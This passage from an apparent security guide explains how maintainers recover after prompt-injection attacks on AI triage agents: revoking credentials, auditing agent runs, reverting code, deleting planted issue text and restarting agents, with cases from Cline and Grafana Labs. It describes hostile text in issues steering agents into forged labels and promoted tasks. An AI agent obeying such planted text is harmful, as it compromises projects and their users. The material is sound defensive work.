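3. Revoke all the old credentials before creating any new ones, and accept that releases will stop for a while.
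4. Try each old credential with a harmless request and confirm that the service refuses it.
5. Create the new credentials, with shorter lifetimes and fewer rights where possible.

Testing the old credentials would have caught Cline's mistake. Rizwan says Cline now tests the revoked credential or matches its fingerprint (a short value calculated from the credential) instead of relying on a page that lists active tokens. The maintainer may not have kept a copy of an old token, so she should record each token's fingerprint when she creates it.

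#### Trace every task from the period

The period to audit starts when the route opened, even if the breach was detected later. Cline's final audit covered every release from 21 December, the day it added the triage workflow, to 17 February. Its staff downloaded each npm package from the original exposure period and compared it file by file with the source code.

Finding that past releases are clean doesn't show that the credentials are safe. Khan recounts that on 11 February, after an earlier audit, Cline told him that all 41 npm versions published in the period matched their source code. That seems to have been true, but somebody still held a working token and used it six days later.

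Besides checking releases, the maintainer of a project with agents should list every agent run in the period and everything it produced, including labels, comments, new issues, branches and pull requests. A forged label or a summary of a stranger's text may have put other tasks in the queue, so every task promoted in the period goes back to her for review. She compares each one with the approval record and promotes it again only if she still wants it.

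Merged code also needs to be reverted and reviewed after a breach. Within a day of confirming its breach, Grafana Labs reverted every change made by the app accounts associated with the attacker. It then spent more than a week reviewing code, including 2,300 pull request reviews in one critical repository. Reverting first is sensible when there are few changes, because maintainers can restore the good ones later.

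#### Remove the text itself

People often forget to remove attacks. Of the 43 that Nakibly and Babo found, 34 were still intact in November 2026, one had changed and eight had disappeared. A single account had removed seven of those eight from its own repositories. Excluding that account's eleven attacks, 30 of the remaining 32 were still readable. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's `wassette`, had removed an attack.

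Closing the issue, as some maintainers had done, leaves its text where an agent searching for duplicates can find it. By then the agent may have more tools or run on a weaker model than the one that first resisted the attack.

The hostile text usually follows a plausible bug report, so the maintainer should first check whether the bug is real and, if it is, describe it in an issue of her own. She can then delete the original, or remove only the hostile passage if other people's comments are worth keeping. If she edits the original, she should check whether her agents' tools can still fetch the earlier version.

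She also has to look for copies, because a bridge may have put the text in another tracker, or the triage agent may have quoted it in a comment. Searching every system in her inventory for a distinctive phrase from the attack should find most copies, but it will miss summaries in different words.

#### Restart the agents

Grafana Labs let work resume in a repository only after it had fully reviewed the repository and switched it to short-lived, narrowly limited credentials. The converter's maintainer can set a similar condition for her agents. She should repeat her planted tests on the route the attacker used and confirm that an ordinary approved task still gets through.

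She may also decide that one of the agents isn't worth restarting. Rizwan says Cline removed its AI triage workflows entirely, and that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.
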